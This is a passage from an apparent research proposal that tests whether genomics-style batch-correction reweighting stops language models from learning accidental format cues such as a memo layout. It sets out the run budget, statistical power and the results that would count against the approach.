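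The zero-strength mixture is the null test. Both kinds of reweighting should give weights close to 1 there, and no method should change the model more than changing the random seed does. Any larger change, or any report of a link, would be a false alarm.

Three strengths and five methods make 15 combinations, but the three that reweight a completely linked mixture are impossible. Training the other 12 with five seeds each would take 60 runs. At 192 GPU-hours per 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 11,500 GPU-hours. Keeping only a tenth of the original mixture would cut that to roughly a tenth. If the trigger's effect typically varied by 4 points between seeds, five runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 points between two methods, so a fall from 30 points to 20 could be confirmed but one from 30 to 27 could not.

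### Results that would count against the idea

If the uncorrected models ignored the memo layout even with a complete link, the experiment would undermine the premise that models readily learn accidental format cues from chunks. The other results would count against particular corrections, or against the need for genomics methods:

- **Random reweighting works as well as chunk reweighting.** The benefit would then come from uneven weights and not from breaking the link.
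- **Chunk reweighting leaves most of the trigger's effect in place.** Removing a correlation from the weighted data would then not be enough to stop a model from learning it, perhaps because large models can memorise the rare combinations.
- **The models deny fewer true claims but also accept more false ones.** The correction would have made them less willing to disagree, which is over-correction.
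- **Hidden-factor reweighting does no better than random reweighting.** Surrogate variable analysis would then be of little use for quirks that nobody has recorded.
- **A current language model finds the memo layout just as reliably by reading samples.** Developers could then skip the statistics and write counterexamples.
- **Only bridging examples work.** Developers could still borrow experimental design from genomics, but they would have little reason to borrow its correction software.

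The first two results would be the most damaging, because chunk reweighting would have failed under the most favorable conditions, where the researchers know the chunks, the layout and the right answers. If it passed, the next test should be the naturally occurring link between LaTeX and SymPy in NuminaMath. The rare combinations are much rarer there, and LaTeX sometimes does belong in the answer, so a method could succeed on the memos and still fail on real data.
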